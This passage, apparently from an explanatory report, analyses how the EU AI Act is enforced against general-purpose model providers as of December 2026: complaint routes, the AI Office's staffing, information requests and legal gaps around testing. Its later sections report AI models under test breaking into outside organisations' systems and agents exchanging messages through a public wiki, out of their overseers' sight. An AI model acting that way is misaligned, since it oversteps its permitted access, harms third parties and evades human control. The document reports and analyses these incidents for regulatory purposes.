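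Article 88(2) is more useful at present because it covers all of an authority's tasks, whether or not a system is high-risk. National authorities can already enforce the Act's bans and its transparency rules. Since 2 December 2026, for example, the Act has prohibited apps that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. If such an app ran on another company's model, an authority could act against the app and ask the Commission to find out what safeguards the model had.

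No Article 88(2) request appears to be publicly known as of 6 December 2026. This is weak evidence that there have been none, because the Act does not require the authority or the Commission to publish a request. But few authorities have been able to send one. Each member state had to name its market surveillance authorities by 2 August 2025, along with a single point of contact for the Commission and the other states. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports the latest EU-wide figure, a European Parliament count showing that only eight of the 27 had notified a single point of contact by March 2026. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* also listed eight, and marked those of Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain as awaiting final adoption.

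The number has probably risen since then. *Single Point of Contact*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes a German contact point that was missing from the Commission's list. But Denmark still had no national supervisor on 6 August 2026, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). Article 75(2a) requires authorities to send their requests through their country's contact point, so a country without one cannot properly use that provision.

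*Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025) found that member states had mostly relied on existing institutions, so new authorities may not be the main problem. Some member states gave the work to their data protection authorities, while others left them out. An existing regulator has inspectors and procedures, but it may have nobody who can tell whether a biased ranking comes from the model or from the software around it. The Act allows member states to call on experts from the scientific panel for a fee, which would help them find out.

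### Other ways to reach the Commission

National authorities are not the only ones who can bring a problem to the Commission.

| Route | Who can use it | Subject | Response required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 88(2) | National authorities | Models | None specified |
| Article 75(3) | National authorities | Information about a model behind a high-risk system | Relevant information within 30 days |
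| Article 75(2a) | National authorities | Systems that only the AI Office supervises | Intention to act, or reasons for not acting, within four months |
| Article 89(2) | Downstream providers | Models | No deadline |
| Article 90 | Scientific panel | Models with EU-level or systemic risk | Decision within two weeks on whether to use powers |
| Article 85, through the Commission's complaints tool | Anyone | Systems that only the AI Office supervises | No deadline |
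| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Models, and systems that only the AI Office supervises | No deadline |

The scientific panel gets the fastest response. It can issue an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute explains that at least a simple majority of the panel's members must support the alert, and that the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or request measures. One biased recruitment tool is unlikely to justify an alert, but evidence that the same model distorted hiring across the EU might.

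The software company that made the tool may be best placed to help the authority. As a downstream provider, it can complain to the Commission that the model's provider withheld information the company was entitled to. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), complainants submit a signed form that gives their reasons and shows that they qualify. The page limits complaints to Articles 53 to 55, but Article 89(2) covers any infringement of the Act. A company could therefore reasonably object if the Commission rejected its complaint for concerning another article.

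The company may still prefer not to complain. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that complaints are not anonymous and that the model's provider can get access to the file if the Commission brings a case. A small company that depends on one supplier has good reason to avoid a public dispute with it. A national authority does not take that risk when it asks the Commission to act.

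Rejected applicants cannot complain directly to the Commission about the model. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts complaints from anyone, but only about systems that the AI Office alone supervises, and expressly excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55. Applicants can complain to a national authority under Article 85, and the authority must take the complaint into account. The Future of Life Institute suggests that such complaints could also concern models, and that the authority could pass them on through Article 88(2). The wording of Article 85 allows this, but the authority would still have to link its request to one of its own tasks. A complaint about a product that uses the model is therefore much more likely to succeed than one about the model alone.

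Someone inside the model's provider may know more than any of these people. According to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026), the Commission opened a whistleblower tool in late November 2025 that lets employees, contractors, shareholders and managers report anonymously. EU law has protected them against retaliation since 2 August 2026, as Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) reported in advance. An engineer who had seen the provider suppress its own bias tests could give the Commission information that the national authority would otherwise have to obtain through Article 75(3).

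### Powers that Article 88 leaves alone

Article 2(7) of the Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, so data protection authorities can still investigate how a provider collected and used personal data to train its model, and can order the provider to stop. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. If a country has also made its data protection authority a market surveillance authority, the same officials might have to ask the Commission to enforce the AI Act against a company that they can fine directly under the GDPR.

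Bodies that enforce equality law also keep their powers. If their work calls for documentation that the Act requires, Article 77 lets them obtain it from the market surveillance authority. They can still approach companies directly where other laws allow it. In the recruitment case, while the Commission was still deciding what to do about the model, an equality body could investigate the employers for discrimination, and a rejected applicant could sue an employer in a national court.

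## Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over model providers took effect in August 2026. That month it sent information requests to more than 30 companies, and in October it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents during their internal tests. As of early December, no formal proceedings against a model provider were publicly known.

### From duties to powers

Providers have had duties under Chapter V since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) described this as the end of a grace period.

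Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission can already ask a company why a model it released in September 2025 has no summary of its training content, but the company has until the 2027 deadline to write one for a model it released in June 2025.

In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler calls the AI Office's approach in the first year, before August 2026, "very cooperative". Mätzler saw this first-hand as a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU.

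The Commission also promised that if a signatory of the code of practice had not yet carried out all its commitments, it would assume good faith and help the company comply. That promise covered only the first year, but the Commission's promise to focus on whether signatories adhere to the code still stands. The Commission has told companies that have not signed to expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

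OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code of practice. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), they committed to reassessing risks after serious incidents, reporting cyber incidents and adding safeguards when risks are no longer acceptable. These commitments give the Commission a more detailed standard to hold them to than Article 55 does. But the code is voluntary, so the Commission can fine a signatory only for infringing the Act itself.

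### The AI Office's capacity

Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff a few days before the powers took effect. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had earlier told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The counts of 36 and over 40 may differ because staff left in the meantime or because they cover different posts.

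Either way, the unit is small. Thirty-six people is about one per company that received a request in August, though other parts of the Office presumably handle the answers on copyright. Parliament's negotiator Brando Benifei told Soares that the Office has the legal powers it needs but that the Commission must give it political backing, resources and technical expertise. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute wrote that information requests "on their own are not enough to enforce the AI Act".

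The Commission's answer is partly that the Office has help, and Virkkunen pointed to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by 10 September ENISA had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. However, ENISA's expertise is in cybersecurity, and model providers must also assess other systemic risks. When journalists asked in September whether the EU needed new safeguards, a Commission spokesperson replied that it already had "everything in place". That is a reasonable claim about the Commission's legal powers, but it does not answer Benifei's point about resources.

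### The first information requests

Reports give three dates for the first requests, but they are compatible. Mätzler dates the requests to Monday 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Virkkunen said on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, covers the Commission's confirming the requests again, to the wider press, on 1 September.

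One set of requests, on safety and security, covered how providers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of their models after release. The other set, on copyright and transparency, went to developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

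Accounts differ on how many companies received each set of questions. Euractiv gives the figure of more than 30 companies for the copyright questions alone. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, gives it for both sets together and says the recipients are in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, which may explain the difference. The Commission may therefore have sent a common set of questions to more than 30 companies and a longer set to the few with the most advanced models.

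The documents were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can decline to answer a simple request and risks a fine only if its answer is wrong or misleading. To compel a reply, the Commission must issue a formal decision. Euractiv describes a similar process here, in which the Commission would send a second request before it could fine the company for not answering the first. Article 101 does not distinguish between simple requests and formal decisions, so the Commission may have chosen the milder approach for its first requests.

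The Commission did not name the recipients. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had received requests. Virkkunen said that the requests did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. Cornelißen, citing Agence Europe, reports that most went to companies outside that dialogue. The August requests therefore do not necessarily show which companies the AI Office suspected or which had satisfied it.

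### What OpenAI and Anthropic told the AI Office

In several incidents that became public between July and September 2026, AI models that OpenAI or Anthropic was testing gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems.

| Company | Outside organisation | Became public | What the company told the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | July | Informed the Commission before publication |
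| Anthropic | Three organisations | July | Informed the Commission before publication |
| OpenAI | RubyGems, a service for sharing software | September | Had filed no formal report when the Commission was asked that month |

The evidence for the two early notices is a remark by a Commission official on 31 July. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an unsigned article, reported the official as saying that both providers had informed the Commission "bilaterally" before the incidents became public. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI published its account on 21 July, so the company must have contacted the Commission by then. The official did not give exact dates or say what the companies had disclosed.

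The RubyGems incident happened in May, but researchers made it public only on 11 September. A Commission spokesperson then confirmed that the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Article 55 requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay". Soares treats the missing report as a breach of that duty, but Euractiv notes that the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

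OpenAI did file a report on another incident, in which its agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, to exchange messages. The company acknowledged the incident publicly on 5 September, and the Commission confirmed two days later that it had a report. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, would not say when the Commission had received it. The date matters because OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the incident for weeks.

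### From close contact to formal questions

Regnier said on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission has these powers under Article 93, but he did not announce that it would use them.

A recall would also be a poor remedy for some of these incidents, because the Commission cannot take a model off the market if the company never released it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could say it had fixed the problem or switched to another model. He suggested that regulators consider restricting models' internet access until the provider has dealt with the safety problems. The Commission could request this under Article 93, but would first have to evaluate the model.

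The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. Virkkunen told the panel that the first information requests had included a question about whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays Euronews' account that the AI Office found these documents insufficient and then sent formal requests. Virkkunen's speech in Dublin that day is weak evidence about these inquiries, because it mentioned information requests without naming any companies and its topics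 closely match those of the August requests. In December, a spokesperson provided better evidence by confirming that both companies had received and answered requests.

The October requests were for more detail about the incidents and whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU, according to people familiar with the matter quoted by Bloomberg (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The location of the victims matters because Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks "at Union level", and the Act defines such risks by their impact on the EU market. A company could argue that an intrusion into a few American firms is little evidence of such an impact. The Commission could reply that a model able to break into one company's systems could as easily have broken into those of a European company.

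### Does the Act cover accidents during testing?

The inquiries depend on whether the Act applies to the incidents, which happened during internal tests. No court has decided this question. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models before a provider places them on the market, and lawyers who spoke to Euronews doubted that the Act applies.

The Act's text supports those doubts. Besides the exemption itself, its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Küsters, of the think tank cep, argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the intrusion at Hugging Face probably falls outside the reporting rules, since the evaluation was internal, the model was unreleased, and the duty to report incidents applies to providers of models on the market. Küsters regards this as a gap in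 the law because companies run their most demanding tests before release. Gianmarco Gori of Vrije Universiteit Brussel likewise told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment when a product enters the market.

The Commission's best textual argument is Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to assess and reduce the systemic risks that a model's "development" could create, as well as those from its release and use. If all work before release were exempt, the word "development" would have little purpose, although it could still cover later work on a model already on the market. Under Recital 114, providers should evaluate their models "in particular prior to" first placing them on the market. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement.

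These provisions can be reconciled if the duty begins when a provider releases a model but covers the risks it should have assessed beforehand. On that reading, a provider that never releases the model never comes under the duty, but one that does release it cannot defend a poor risk assessment by pointing out that it did the assessment before release.

The facts of the Hugging Face case fall on both sides of that line. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* describes one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, as "a released product, available in Europe". OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 earlier in July, according to DW, and Axios places the intrusion in the week before 21 July, so Sol was probably on the market by then. However, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that OpenAI's own technical report found that a research model for internal use had "the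 broadest confirmed role in the incident".

Andrš argues that even models a company never releases may fall under the Act. Recital 97 offers some support, because it excludes a provider's own model only if the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission could argue that a research model that helps build commercial models is essential to the company's products. But this would be a strained reading of the recital, and a recital cannot override Article 2(8).

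The exemption also has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", but the argument that this covers a model that reaches real companies' systems is probably weak. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not intend their models to leave the test environment.

The Commission's most promising case is therefore about risk assessment for models on the market. It could use the intrusion as evidence that the company had underestimated what a commercial model could do, or had failed to act on its test results, without having to treat the intrusion itself as the infringement. Bloomberg's sources described a broader theory, in which the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That theory would conflict directly with Article 2(8), particularly for models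 that the companies never released.

It is also unclear which incidents providers must report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, disagrees with Küsters and considers the Hugging Face incident reportable, but warns that future incidents may not be. If an accident involves only an unreleased model, the AI Office may have to rely on the company to report it voluntarily. Küsters suggests that the Commission settle how providers should report such incidents, through the code of practice, guidance or a separate mechanism.

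The companies may also have a defence based on timing. The RubyGems and Hugging Face incidents happened after the Chapter V duties began to apply but before the Commission could impose fines. Because EU law restricts retroactive penalties, OpenAI could argue that the Commission can fine it only for conduct since 2 August 2026. The Commission might answer that a deficient risk assessment or a missing incident report remains an infringement until the company corrects it.

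### The report of 4 December

Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which would allow it to move towards a fine. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg the proceedings could open that month but might slip to January. Neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's request for comment. Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) carried the story the same evening.

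The Commission did not confirm the plan. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was "currently assessing the replies received from both OpenAI and Anthropic". Stanciuc's article of 6 December reported no further steps.
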